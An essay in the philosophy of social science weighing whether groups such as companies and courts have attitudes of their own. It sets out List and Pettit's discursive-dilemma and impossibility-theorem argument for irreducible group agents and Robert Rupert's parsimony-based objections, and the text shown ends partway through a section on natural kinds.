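# Do group attitudes explain anything their members' attitudes do not? Indispensability and parsimony in the case for group minds

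## What the dispute is about

The philosophical debate about group minds is over whether companies, courts, committees and other organised groups have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. It starts from ordinary sentences such as "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system". Social scientists often write in the same way. Economists model firms as single actors with beliefs and preferences, and scholars of international relations have modelled whole states that way. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), argue that some groups do have such attitudes, because the members' attitudes do not adequately explain what these groups do. Robert Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, replies that the members, their communications and the physical materials they handle already seem to explain all of it, so a further mental state belonging to the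 group would be unnecessary.

For much of the twentieth century, analytic philosophers dismissed the idea of group minds. According to Townsend's *Groups with minds of their own making*, they thought it plainly false, metaphysically unscientific, and politically dangerous because it might encourage totalitarian ideologies. The idea is now respectable and has several prominent defenders, most notably Pettit, but the debate continues. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), for example, contrasts List and Pettit's account with an evolutionary one that draws on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello.

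### Three questions about one sentence

Is the sentence about Microsoft true? Does Microsoft itself, as a single thing, have the mental state of intending? If so, does that state explain anything? People easily confuse these questions, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing them.

Rupert argues that a sentence attributing a mental state to a group can be true even if the group has no mental states. He compares such sentences to a census statistic. "The average American family consists of 3.14 persons" was true, or nearly true, in 2000 because of facts about many families, though no family has 3.14 members. Similarly, facts about executives and programmers might make it true that Microsoft intends to develop an operating system, even if Microsoft itself has no intentions. Someone who denies that companies have intentions can therefore still accept business reports that attribute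 intentions to them.

A thing can also, at least in principle, have a property that adds nothing to an explanation. Rupert's example is a rigid body, whose mass is the sum of the masses of its parts. The mass of the whole may have no causal power beyond theirs, but the body would still have a mass according to physics. He doubts that groups can acquire mental states so easily, but the example shows that whether a company has an intention and whether that intention explains anything are separate questions, and that getting from one to the other requires an argument.

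### The terms

An *attitude* is a mental state directed at a proposition or a goal, such as a judge's belief that the parties had a contract. A *group attitude* is an attitude that a group holds as a single subject, such as a court's belief that the parties had a contract, as distinct from the beliefs of its judges.

The dispute between List and Pettit and their critics is only about group attitudes in this sense, which List calls "corporate" attitudes in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*. Much everyday talk about what groups think is not about corporate attitudes. List distinguishes them from aggregate and common attitudes, neither of which implies that the collective is an agent. An aggregate attitude is a summary of what individuals think, which an observer can produce by a rule such as majority or average, as in "this generation of teenagers likes Facebook". A common attitude is one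 that every member holds, believes every other member to hold, believes every other member to believe the others to hold, and so on. Beliefs of this kind keep a banknote valuable.

List gives a functionalist account of what it would take for a group to have a mind. He identifies a mental state by the role it plays, not by what it is made of. A belief is any state that has the role of representing a system's surroundings, a desire is any state that has the role of setting a target, and an agent is a system that acts to reach its targets in line with its representations. The definition is deliberately minimal. List accepts that a thermostat might satisfy it trivially, and he sees no reason in principle why a sufficiently sophisticated robot could not satisfy it less trivially.

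Rupert asks the narrower question of whether groups have *cognitive states*. He provisionally defines these as states that contribute distinctively to producing intelligent behaviour, which is what cognitive science sets out to explain. He thinks it somewhat plausible that anything with mental states also has cognitive states. If so, groups that lack cognitive states have no mental states either. The two sides therefore do not always judge groups by the same standard, since a state could play the role List describes yet barely resemble anything in a cognitive psychologist's model of a person.

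Four further terms describe how a group's attitudes might be related to its members.

*Supervenience* means that nothing can differ at the group level unless something differs among the members or their relations. If a board favoured a merger on Monday and opposes it on Tuesday, something has changed in the members' views, their votes or the rules that connect them.

*Reduction* is a closer relation. A fact about a group reduces to facts about its members when we can restate it in terms of those facts or derive it from them. List's example comes from the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that the industrial working class's resolve to resist laws against trade unions is nothing but the resolve of all or most industrial workers.

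*Elimination* means denying that the supposed item exists. List, for example, holds that interactions between individuals best explain a stampede. On this view, the crowd itself has no aim, even if one might say that it was trying to get out.

A lower-level arrangement *realizes* a higher-level state when it makes that state hold on a particular occasion. *Group minds and explanatory simplicity* (Sprevak and Statham 2015) describes a group-level account on which Microsoft's employees, interacting with one another and with their equipment, realize the company's cognitive states. A different workforce might realize the same intention ten years later.

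*Eliminativism about group attitudes* is the view that our account of what exists should not include them. *Redundant realism* is the view that group agents exist but the facts about them reduce to facts about their members. A group under a dictator is the easy case, since its attitudes are just the dictator's. List and Pettit defend *non-redundant realism*, the view that group agents exist and that facts about them are not "readily reducible" to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012), a critique of their argument, takes this wording from their book. The word "readily" is important because a fact can be very hard to derive from other facts without being anything over and above them.

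### What neither side disputes

List's *Group agency and social ontology* summarises his work with Pettit as defending the claims that good social science often requires ascribing intentional states to groups and that group agency nevertheless has "individualistic" foundations. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency*, which goes on to attack their view, likewise reads them as taking a group to consist of nothing more than its members, organised in a certain structure. Their commitment to supervenience rules out an older view, which they associate with the German jurist Otto von Gierke, that something beyond the members animates the group. Nobody in this debate holds that older view.

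Rupert agrees about the dependence but counts it against treating the group state as a separate thing. He argues that, in the standard examples, the states of individuals would realize any state that one might credit to the group. List, by contrast, compares the case to the relation between a person's mind and brain as many philosophers understand it: beliefs depend entirely on neurons, yet talk of beliefs cannot be translated into talk of neurons. Both sides can accept supervenience, so it cannot settle the dispute. It is also not entirely clear what List and Pettit mean by it. In a generally favourable review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Raimo Tuomela complains that they never say whether the dependence is conceptual, epistemic or ontological. He also observes that their case for the group's autonomy rests mainly on the difficulty of deriving group-level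 facts from individual-level ones.

Both sides also set consciousness aside. Rupert does so partly out of fairness, because there is so little evidence that groups could have experiences that an argument about consciousness would end too quickly to be informative. List defines agents without mentioning experience. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) argues tentatively that group agents have no experiences, but still holds that they exist. One can therefore deny that there is anything it is like to be Microsoft and still claim that Microsoft has intentions.

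### Two explanations, two arguments

The remaining dispute is about explanation, and Sprevak and Statham's operating system example illustrates the rival explanations. The individual-level explanation starts with the executives, who believe that the company needs a new system, want it within three years and intend to do what is necessary to get it. They divide the goal into parts. Programmers form beliefs about their own part (for example, that the user interface will need two years of work) and report to the executives in regular consultations. The explanation also covers emails, memos, hard drives, departmental structure and the rules that channel everyone's work. It is already very large, and it attributes beliefs only to human beings.

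The group-level explanation can keep all of this. It adds that teams, divisions or the company as a whole also have cognitive states, which cause and modify one another much as a person's do. There are arguments both for and against positing these additional states.

The argument for including them is an *explanatory indispensability* argument. In its bare form it runs:

1. Our best explanation of what some groups do attributes attitudes to the groups themselves and cannot do without them.
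2. We have reason to believe in whatever our best explanations cannot do without.
3. So we have reason to believe in group attitudes.

Roth (2014) sets out a version of this argument in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, and points out that the explanatory theory has to be both better than its rivals and good enough in absolute terms to support a belief that many people find incredible. A well-established theory in physics might meet that standard, but social science has serious competing theories that mention only individuals, so a reader who cannot believe in group minds may reject the first premise. The argument also fails if the theory is only a convenient instrument. For example, international-relations theorists who model a country as wanting to cut its defence budget do not usually suppose that the country wants anything.

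Roth is not sure that Pettit means to argue this way. He suggests that Pettit's point may be about *practical indispensability*, meaning that people who take part in a group and want to achieve its purposes have to hold it to standards of consistency, whatever an outside observer needs to explain it. That argument depends much less on the state of social science and needs separate treatment.

The argument for leaving group attitudes out is an argument from *parsimony*, the preference, other things equal, for explanations that posit fewer things or fewer kinds of thing. Philosophers call the principle Ockham's razor. In its bare form:

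1. An explanation that attributes attitudes only to the members adequately accounts for what groups do.
2. We should not posit something that adds nothing to an adequate explanation, unless we have some other reason to believe in it.
3. So, unless there is such a reason, we should not posit group attitudes.

The second premises of the two arguments are different claims. In one argument, the premise is that we have reason to believe in something if it does explanatory work. In the other, it is that we have no reason to believe in something that does no explanatory work, unless there is evidence of another sort. Someone could consistently accept either premise and reject the other. Both parties accept both, at least where groups are concerned, so they disagree directly about whether group attitudes do any explanatory work.

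Rupert says that if a group has mental states, "those states must do causal-explanatory work". He also calls the matter empirical and allows that future research might find such work for them. List accepts that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that a particular group is an agent, because we don't presume that groups are agents as we do with human beings. That presumption about human beings rests on what we know about people in general, and only persistent and global irrationality overturns it.

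### Where the razor cuts

List and Pettit, like their critics, mean to respect parsimony, and Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, finds their position worth attacking for that reason. List and Pettit ascribe no more mentality to a group than they think its behaviour requires, and criticise other philosophers for seeing agents everywhere. On their view, several people who act together, each on the basis of what she expects the others to do, do not yet make up a further agent. Moen also reports that Pettit accepts a metaphorical reading of talk about what the bond market or the electorate wants, and Roth notes that the 2011 book counts commercial firms as agents but not markets.

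Markets are a good test because they can look like minds. List describes the Iowa Presidential Election Market, where people trade bets that pay one dollar if a given candidate wins, so that a price of 50 cents reflects a degree of belief of one half. When viewers thought that Barack Obama had done worse than Mitt Romney in their first televised debate of 2012, the price of the Democratic bet fell, as though the market had changed its mind. The market's "beliefs" also tend towards consistency. If a bet on an outcome and a bet against it together cost less than a dollar, a trader can buy both and make a certain profit, and such opportunities should disappear in equilibrium. But this consistency is a by-product of traders pursuing gains, and List sees no reason to count the market as a believer in addition to them. The electorate is a still weaker candidate, because its majority opinions may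 contradict one another, as we would expect if no single agent held them, and what it "prefers" can depend on the rule for counting votes.

Rupert and Moen think the same reasoning undermines the case for group minds in companies and courts. If incentives and trades are all we need to understand the market, then votes, memos and procedures should be all we need to understand Microsoft. List and Pettit don't extend the reasoning that far because of the discursive dilemma, in which consistent individual judgments yield inconsistent majority judgments on connected propositions. An opinion poll can leave such a contradiction unresolved, but a court has to give a ruling and reasons for it, so it may have to adopt a view that most of its judges reject.

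## List and Pettit's argument that group attitudes are irreducible

Suppose that three judges, A, B and C, have to decide whether a defendant must compensate an injured plaintiff. By law he is liable if and only if his negligence caused the injury and he had a duty of care towards the plaintiff. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the judges these views:

| | Did he cause the harm? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
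|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No judge has made a mistake in logic. A and B each think one of the two conditions fails, so they reject liability, while C thinks both hold and accepts it. But the majority answers in the bottom row are inconsistent given the law the court has to apply. This can happen because different pairs of judges form the majorities for causation (A and C) and for duty (B and C), and only C belongs to both.

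If the court uses a *conclusion-based procedure*, the judges vote only on liability and find the defendant not liable by two votes to one. If it uses a *premise-based procedure*, they vote on causation and on duty, and those results determine the ruling. A majority accepts each premise, so the court finds the defendant liable even though two of its three judges believe he is not.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in 1986, and it later became known as the "doctrinal paradox". *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) mentions earlier versions by Vacca from 1922 and Guilbaud from 1952. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, prefers the name *discursive dilemma*, because the problem can arise in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, with or without a legal doctrine, and because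 it is a hard choice and not strictly a paradox. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule the majority. Pettit calls the second option *collectivising reason*.

The premise-based procedure is the most familiar way to collectivise reason, but a group can also work backwards from its conclusion. The court could keep the majority's verdict of no liability and give up its finding on causation or duty. Legal doctrine discourages this by putting the premises first, but a party or a committee might do it. The dilemma also arises when a single reason is enough for the conclusion. Suppose an appellant should get a retrial if the first court heard inadmissible evidence or if someone forced him to confess. One judge may accept only the first ground, another only the second, and a third neither. A majority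 then rejects each ground, yet a majority also favours a retrial.

### Decisions spread over time

Pettit accepts that people on a committee often agree about what to do while disagreeing about why, and then have no shared premises to vote on. But he points out that a group's earlier decisions can serve as premises for its later ones, so the problem can still matter outside courtrooms.

Pettit's example is a political party whose members vote in March not to raise taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September they have to decide whether to increase other spending. Member A wants to pay for more defence by cutting elsewhere. B wants to spend more elsewhere and cut defence. C wants to spend more on both and raise taxes. Leaving borrowing aside, each member's budget is coherent. But two of the three members oppose higher taxes, two want more defence spending and two want more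 spending elsewhere, and he thinks that a party that adopted all three majority positions would become a laughing-stock.

Pettit thinks nearly every group with a purpose will face such cases. Such a group has to judge what opportunities it has and how best to achieve its ends. Sooner or later its past judgments will already imply an answer to a new question, and most members may want to answer it differently. If the group lets the contradiction stand, some of its actions will work against others, and it will lose its hold on members and the respect of outsiders. It can drop an earlier commitment instead, but if it always did so, nobody could take its commitments seriously. Pettit concludes that such groups must often let past judgments decide new questions, whatever the majority now thinks. He argues from the pressures on groups, using invented cases as illustrations, and allows that a group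 may occasionally live with an inconsistency, openly or covertly.

### A decision that every member rejects

At least one judge agreed with the court's ruling. With two premises there will always be such a member, because two majorities of the same group must overlap, but with three there may be none. Pettit describes an employee-owned firm whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

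| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, so under a premise-based procedure the firm decides to give up the pay rise, although all three employees think it should not.

This is a counterexample to the simplest reductions, such as Quinton's, on which a group's attitude is just the attitude of all or most of its members. Nobody could work out the firm's decision by summarising what the employees think about the pay rise. Pettit extends the point to intentions. As soon as the premise votes are in, the chair can announce that the group intends to forgo the rise, though at that moment no member intends this. The members will come to intend to play their parts, since the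 group can act only through them. But Pettit regards these intentions as effects of the group's intention, not as what constitutes it. The votes alone cannot establish this causal claim.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, prove that neither majority voting nor any other rule of a certain broad kind can always give consistent results while following the members' views on each question. Their theorem is about *judgment aggregation functions*, which take every member's judgments on some connected propositions and return the group's judgments on the same propositions. These must include at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and "not both P and Q". In the liability case, P is causation, Q is duty, and "P and Q" amounts to liability.

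List and Pettit look for a function that meets three conditions:

- *Universal domain:* The function gives a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member is individually rational.
- *Anonymity:* If the members swap their sets of judgments among themselves, the result stays the same. Nobody's judgments have special weight.
- *Systematicity:* The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

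The group's judgments must also be *complete*, meaning that for each proposition in question the group accepts either it or its negation, and *consistent*, meaning that everything the group accepts could be true together. (List and Pettit define consistency more weakly, as never accepting both a proposition and its negation, so they add *deductive closure*, which requires the group to accept any of the propositions in question that follows from what it already accepts.) The theorem is that, for a group of two or more, no function meets the three conditions and always produces complete and consistent judgments.

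The pattern of votes from the court is enough to prove the three-member case. Member 1 accepts both P and Q, member 2 accepts P and rejects Q, and member 3 rejects P and accepts Q. So members 1 and 2 accept P, members 1 and 3 accept Q, and members 2 and 3 accept "not both P and Q". Universal domain requires the function to give some result for these votes. Systematicity requires the same verdict on any two propositions that the same people accept, and anonymity makes it irrelevant who those people are, so together they require the same verdict on propositions with equally many supporters. Since P, Q and "not both P and Q" have two supporters each, the group has to accept all three or reject all three.

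The group must either accept all three propositions (P, Q, and "not both P and Q") or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept their negations, so it accepts "P and Q" while also accepting that P is false and that Q is false, which is again a contradiction. Therefore, no function of this kind can always produce complete and consistent judgments.

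The proof does not depend on majority rule, so it applies equally to a rule that requires two-thirds support or one that adopts the minority's view. It also extends to larger groups. In a court of nine, suppose that four judges accept both P and Q, one accepts only P, one accepts only Q, and three accept neither. P, Q, and the negation of "P and Q" then have five supporters each, so the same reasoning applies. In a group with an even number of members, an even split over "P and Q" is enough, because that proposition and its negation then have equal support.

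The result resembles Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences, and List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, compare it with two established results of that sort. According to *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026), neither Arrow's theorem nor List and Pettit's covers the other, and List and Pettit's founded the study of judgment aggregation in propositional logic. Later researchers have proved stronger theorems. *Applying Fourier Analysis to Judgment Aggregation* (2018) strengthens the 2002 result, but notes that other work had basically covered both theorems already.

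### How groups avoid the problem

Real groups do reach consistent judgments, so they must give up at least one of the conditions. List and Pettit discuss several ways to do this, with very different implications for whether group attitudes are anything beyond the members' own.

A group can give up universal domain if discussion brings its members' views into line. The members don't have to agree, as long as we can arrange them from left to right so that, on each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands to one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every proposition, and the group's judgments are consistent because hers are. We cannot arrange the three judges in this way. C, the only judge who supports liability, cannot stand in the middle, because there would be a judge who rejects it on each side. Putting C at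 either end separates the two supporters of causation or the two supporters of duty.

A group can give up anonymity by giving one person, or a few, the authority to decide. List and Pettit think company directors implicitly have this role, subject to appeal and, in extreme cases, a shareholder revolt. A group can also give up systematicity by treating some propositions as prior to others, as the premise-based procedure does. Or it can give up completeness and leave some questions open, for example by requiring unanimity, though Pettit thinks this would leave groups unable to agree on many pressing matters. List and Pettit do not think it is feasible to give up consistency or deductive closure.

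When the members' views can be ordered along a single dimension, the group has the views of its middle member, and when a dictator decides, it has the dictator's. In both cases, one member holds all of the group's views. The group can hold a set of views that no member holds when it gives up systematicity and lets its judgments on some propositions settle others. The theorem alone therefore does not show that any actual group has attitudes that differ from its members'. To show that, List and Pettit also need the claim that many groups disagree in patterns that can make majority judgments inconsistent, and that they deal with this by collectivising reason.

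### Proposition-wise and set-wise supervenience

List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, distinguish two ways a group's judgment could depend on its members' judgments, even if it can go against what all of them think. If the dependence is *proposition-wise*, the members' judgments on a proposition determine the group's judgment on that same proposition. If it is *set-wise*, the group's judgment depends on the members' whole sets of judgments across many propositions. They argue that if the group is to be rational, the dependence cannot generally be proposition-wise and has to be set-wise.

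If the court in the liability table follows the premise-based procedure, it finds the defendant liable. Suppose a second court follows the same procedure and its judges hold the same views, except that B also denies that there was a duty of care. A and B are still against liability and C is still for it, but only C now accepts the duty, so that premise fails and the second court finds the defendant not liable. The two courts give opposite rulings even though their judges agree, one for one, about liability. So we cannot work out a court's ruling on liability from its judges' views on liability alone, though in both cases we can if we also know their views on causation and duty.

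We also need to know the procedure, since the judges in the original table would have found the defendant not liable if they had voted on liability alone. Pettit therefore includes the members' dispositions to accept a procedure among the facts that determine what the group thinks. Reproducing those dispositions and all the members' judgments would also reproduce the group's judgments and intentions.

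The word "generally" is needed because some rational groups' judgments do depend on their members' judgments proposition by proposition. A dictator's group is one example, and there are others because systematicity is a stronger condition than proposition-wise dependence. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) divides systematicity into two conditions. *Independence* requires the group to settle each proposition using only the members' judgments on it, and *neutrality* requires the group to treat every proposition in the same way. Proposition-wise supervenience needs only independence, so the 2002 theorem does not quite exclude it.

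Suppose, for instance, that the court answers yes to a question if all three judges do, and otherwise answers no. With the votes in the table, it would answer no on causation, duty and liability. These answers are consistent, and each depends only on the votes on that question. The rule violates neutrality because a "yes" needs three votes and a "no" needs only one. But its answers become inconsistent if the court must also decide whether at least one of the two conditions, causation or duty, holds. All three judges think so, and the court would have to answer yes after denying both conditions.

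The course cites later theorems that do not assume neutrality. They show that, when the propositions have enough logical connections, no rational group can satisfy independence while also respecting unanimous judgments and having no dictator. These theorems support the 2006 conclusion better than the original theorem does, because the original assumes systematicity, which researchers soon came to regard as a very strong requirement and which List and Pettit themselves call demanding.

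### The argument for non-redundant realism

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit build on these results to argue for non-redundant realism. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A group is an agent only if it forms representations and goals, acts on them, and keeps them reasonably consistent over time.
2. A group has no source of attitudes apart from its members, so it has to form its attitudes by aggregating theirs in some way.
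3. No method of aggregation can guarantee complete and consistent attitudes if it works for all combinations of views, gives members equal weight, and settles each proposition separately and in the same way.
4. So a group whose members disagree and have an equal say can be reliably rational only if its attitude to some propositions depends on what the members think about others.
5. Its attitude to a proposition can then differ from the attitude of most of its members, or even all of them, to the same proposition.
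6. So there is no easy translation of statements about the group's attitudes into statements about its members' attitudes.
7. Some groups are agents of this kind, and we would be less able to explain and predict what they do if we took no account of their attitudes.
8. So group agents exist, and facts about them are not readily reducible to facts about individuals.

The third step is an undisputed mathematical result. The first depends on the functionalist definition of an agent, which many philosophers accept for other purposes. The argument depends mainly on the seventh step, which does not follow from the first six. Those establish a mismatch between what a group thinks about a proposition and what its members think about it, but an explanation of the group's conduct can also cite everything else the members think and do. Critics rely on this, and Moen objects that List and Pettit underestimate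 the strategic interaction between members.

The claim that group attitudes are "not readily reducible" is weaker than it may sound. Anyone who has the table and knows the procedure can derive the ruling in the liability case by counting the votes on causation and on duty, then applying the law. But we cannot replace the sentence "the court believes that the defendant is liable" with a sentence about what the judges believe about his liability. In a large company, the full derivation would involve many votes, offices and past commitments, and it might be easier to predict the company's conduct from its declared policy alone than by tracing them all.

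The irreducibility claim is about what we can translate or derive without great difficulty, and it is compatible with supervenience. Pettit also argues that members have to think of their group's commitments as what "we" believe, and that nobody can translate this "we" into talk about named individuals. This would give group attitudes a practical role for members even if a social scientist could manage without them.

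The position differs from that of Thomas Hobbes, who also accepted group agents. Hobbes held that a group becomes an agent when its members authorise a person or a smaller body to speak and act for them. Pettit counts this as redundant realism, because we could express everything we say about such a group by talking about individuals and what they have authorised. He thinks a group whose members jointly collectivise reason is different, because it need not have a spokesman whose opinions it simply adopts.

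### Group agents, mere collections and fictions

A theory of group attitudes has to say which groups have them. If a group had an attitude whenever most of its members did, then, as Pettit points out, we would have to count a further subject for every subset of people in which a majority shared an attitude. Other philosophers require more than agreement. On Michael Bratman's account, for example, you and I share an intention to do something when each of us intends that we do it, each of us intends this partly because we both do, and all of this is common knowledge between us.

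Pettit thinks that this kind of mutual awareness still isn't enough to make a group an agent. The members might all know and accept a convention that the group believes whatever the majority votes for on the day. The group could then contradict itself over time, as the party would with its budget, and lack the unity we expect of anything with beliefs. He therefore counts only what he calls *integrated* groups as agents, which have a shared purpose and collectivise reason in pursuing it. A useful test is whether the group has to answer for a new vote that conflicts with its record. We would criticise a party that campaigned for lower taxes and more spending of every kind, and the party would have to give an answer, whereas nobody has to answer for the same majorities in an opinion poll.

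Pettit considers several reasons to doubt that an integrated group really has attitudes, rather than only behaving as if it did. Someone might hold that beliefs require inherently mental material, but few philosophers now think that brain tissue is inherently mental either. Control from outside would also be a reason for doubt, but the group forms its judgments internally. Another possible objection is that attitudes get their content from natural selection or training, which a committee lacks. Pettit replies that the committee's judgments get their content from the words its members use to express them.

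These replies are brief, and they work only for someone who already accepts that playing the right functional role is normally enough for having a mind. Pettit also claims only a limited kind of mind for groups. He says a group has no perception or memory of its own, its beliefs are recorded verdicts without degrees of confidence, and it has views only on the narrow range of matters that concern its purpose. He describes such persons as "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic".

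In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) returns to the sceptics and rejects three ways of treating group agents as fictions. If group agents are *expressive* fictions, talk of their agency is metaphorical. If they are *pragmatic* fictions, the agency really belongs to some individual or set of individuals. If they are *theoretical* fictions, they play no indispensable role in our theory of the social world.

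The voting results count most clearly against treating group agents as pragmatic fictions. In the firm that gives up its pay rise, no employee thinks that it should, so the judgment cannot be that of one employee or a faction, as it could be in a firm that always followed its owner's wishes. The results also count against the metaphorical reading, at least if the metaphor is shorthand for what most members think. They are much less decisive against the view that group agents are theoretical fictions. Someone who holds this view can agree that the firm's judgment about the pay rise differs from every employee's, and still explain the outcome by the nine votes on the premises and the rule for combining them. Rupert has this kind of explanation in mind when he denies that groups need cognitive states of their own.

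## Rupert's argument that group cognitive states explain nothing further

Rupert developed his case over four papers, and he does not claim in any of them to prove that group minds are impossible. In *Minding one's cognitive systems* (2005), he allowed that appeals to group minds might turn out to be indispensable in the social or cognitive sciences, but he thought this unlikely. Szanto, who defends group minds, shares Rupert's assumption that we cannot reasonably credit groups with beliefs or intentions unless we are prepared to credit them with minds.

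Rupert's *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds* (2011) assesses two arguments for group minds, one from effects that no individual intended and the other from similarities between how groups and individuals function. It also discusses a general argument against group cognition, based on Ockham's razor, which *Against Group Cognitive States* (2014) sets out in detail. In *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (2019), Rupert asks what evidence could show that a company's belief is the same sort of thing as a person's.

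### Sally's job offer

The 2014 argument runs:

1. If nobody can establish that group cognitive states do distinctive causal-explanatory work, and we have no independent reason to believe in them, we should tentatively conclude that they do not exist.
2. As things stand, nobody can establish this, and we have no such reason.
3. So we should tentatively conclude that group cognitive states do not exist.

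To support the second premise, Rupert returns to the sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" and asks what the company's intention might explain. It might explain, for example, why Microsoft hires new staff. He imagines a new employee, Sally, who has received a letter offering her a job, has a key to an office on the Microsoft campus, and is paid from an account in the company's name. People in human resources talked to one another, members of a hiring committee each voted to make the offer, and someone sent the letter. Rupert thinks that what such people thought, said and did entirely accounts for the letter, the key and the salary. He calls it "gratuitous" to add a cognitive state of Microsoft as a single entity.

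Rupert's conclusion is tentative because he regards the question as empirical. His argument is also only about *cognitive* states. He does not deny that groups have other properties with effects of their own, and in 2019 he gives the example of a terrace that collapses under the weight of the people on it. The clause about independent reasons is partly meant to protect individual minds, which critics say the same parsimony argument would eliminate in favour of neurons. Rupert replies that each of us has first-person evidence of having a mind.

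### Three ways round the argument

According to Rupert, the sentence "Microsoft intends to develop an operating system" could be true even if Microsoft has no intention. Facts about employees and their equipment could make it true, just as facts about actual families can make it true that the average family has 3.14 persons. Rupert takes a state to be a property that some individual thing has, and the facts about employees and equipment need not give Microsoft such a property.

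He treats shared intentions the same way. When several people move a heavy table, they do intend to move it. When a team wins, each player may care about winning and believe that the others care too. On his view, we need no cognitive states beyond these attitudes to explain how many games the team wins.

A defender of group minds might instead concede that group states have no effects of their own and argue that groups have them anyway, as in the example of the rigid body's mass. Perhaps our best theory of individual cognition entails that anything with the right structure has cognitive states, and some groups have that structure. Rupert replies that typical groups lack it, because they lack mental representations of the kind that cognitive scientists have found useful in explaining individuals. He sees little prospect of finding a group equivalent of, for example, holding items in short-term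 memory.

Group actions also differ from individual actions. A person might warn the police by flipping a light switch, and flip the switch by reaching for it. This chain ends in a fairly independent motor routine. When a company acts, the chain normally ends in an employee, who has her own decision-making system and motor routines. Rupert accepts that there could be exceptions, such as a company that acts through an automated factory. He says these differences defeat only the claim that groups get cognitive states as a by-product of our theory of individuals, and he does not conclude from them that groups lack minds.

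A third reply appeals to norms. We hold groups to standards of rationality, and Pettit's test for an integrated group is whether it has to answer for contradicting its record. Perhaps being held to such standards is enough to make a group a cognitive agent. Rupert answers that norms "do not appear from nowhere". Individuals invent them, learn them from others and agree to be bound by them. They also write policy statements and later decide whether to comply. The ordinary mechanisms of individual cognition explain all these steps.

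This is a good answer to anyone who thinks norms are evidence of some further cause. It is less effective against Pettit, who can agree that individuals make and enforce the norms but maintain that they are holding the group itself to account. List and Pettit make a related argument about blame in their book. They think the blame we can properly assign to individual members sometimes adds up to less than the act deserves, and that the group must bear the rest. Rupert replies that intuitions about blame carry no weight in cognitive science, where they are simply more behaviour to explain. Only someone who already agrees that cognitive science should decide the question has reason to accept this reply.

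### Cognition as the work of a lasting system

People behave differently in groups, so a group can contribute to its members' intelligent behaviour, but that does not make the group's own states cognitive. A tree contributes to intelligent behaviour when someone looks at it and talks knowledgeably about its biology, but the tree is not thinking. Rupert therefore needs a principled way to separate cognitive states from other causes of intelligent behaviour. He proposes that a state is cognitive if and only if it belongs to a mechanism in what cognitive scientists call a *cognitive architecture*, a relatively lasting, integrated set of mechanisms that produces intelligent behaviour. His main evidence is that virtually all successful approaches to modelling the mind distinguish a lasting architecture from causes that come and go.

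In the 2019 paper, Rupert measures integration by how dependably mechanisms contribute together:

1. Take the mechanisms that have contributed to any kind of intelligent behaviour in a person, and form every set of two or more of them.
2. For each kind of behaviour, and for every way of dividing each set into two parts, find the probability that one part contributes given that the other does.
3. Rank these probabilities and look for a natural gap between the high ones and the low ones.
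4. Count how often each mechanism appears in the sets above the gap.
5. If another gap separates the mechanisms that appear often from those that appear rarely, the frequent ones make up the cognitive system.

Rupert's example is a person walking around obstacles. She uses four mechanisms: one detects edges, one works out distance from the difference between the images in her two eyes, one works out shape from shading, and one controls movement. These four already yield fifty conditional probabilities: two for each of the six pairs, six for each of the four sets of three, and fourteen for the full set. If the shading mechanism is contributing, the edge detector almost certainly is too. If we know only that the movement mechanism is contributing, the shading mechanism is less likely to be, because people can also cross a familiar room in the dark. These are plausible estimates, and Rupert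 does not present them as measurements.

A mechanism scores higher on the measure if it helps with many different tasks, in combination with different mechanisms. A special-purpose tool may score highly on its one task, but it will not contribute to enough of a person's other behaviour to count as part of her cognitive system. Rupert devised the measure for a debate about whether a person's mind can extend into her tools. A mechanism's location does not matter, so a phone might qualify if someone used it in enough different ways. The measure doesn't require a central controller either, which should encourage defenders of group minds, since a company could qualify even if it had nothing corresponding to a single inner self.

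But a group would need more than a lasting organisation. Researchers would first have to identify some intelligent behaviour of the group that needs explaining, which Rupert thinks is hard. They would then have to show that an integrated set of mechanisms in the group produces it. Even that would not be enough if the members' own cognitive architectures already explained the behaviour, because he thinks positing another architecture for the group would then be unnecessary. His account of cognition therefore does not replace the argument from parsimony.

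### Could groups have a different kind of mind?

Cognitive scientists have described human vision, memory and movement in great and often peculiar detail. According to one proposal, for example, the motor system copies each outgoing command to a circuit that predicts where the limb will land, in time to correct the movement. If group cognition had to match human cognition at that level of detail, looking for it would be hopeless. Defenders of group minds can reply that this standard is chauvinistic, and that groups have cognitive states of a different kind.

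Rupert has some sympathy with this reply but thinks its supporters have to explain what makes the two kinds varieties of the same thing. Otherwise "belief" might be like "jade", a single name for two different minerals. He asks whether the beliefs of people and groups belong to one *natural kind*, a category in nature that a successful science could discover.

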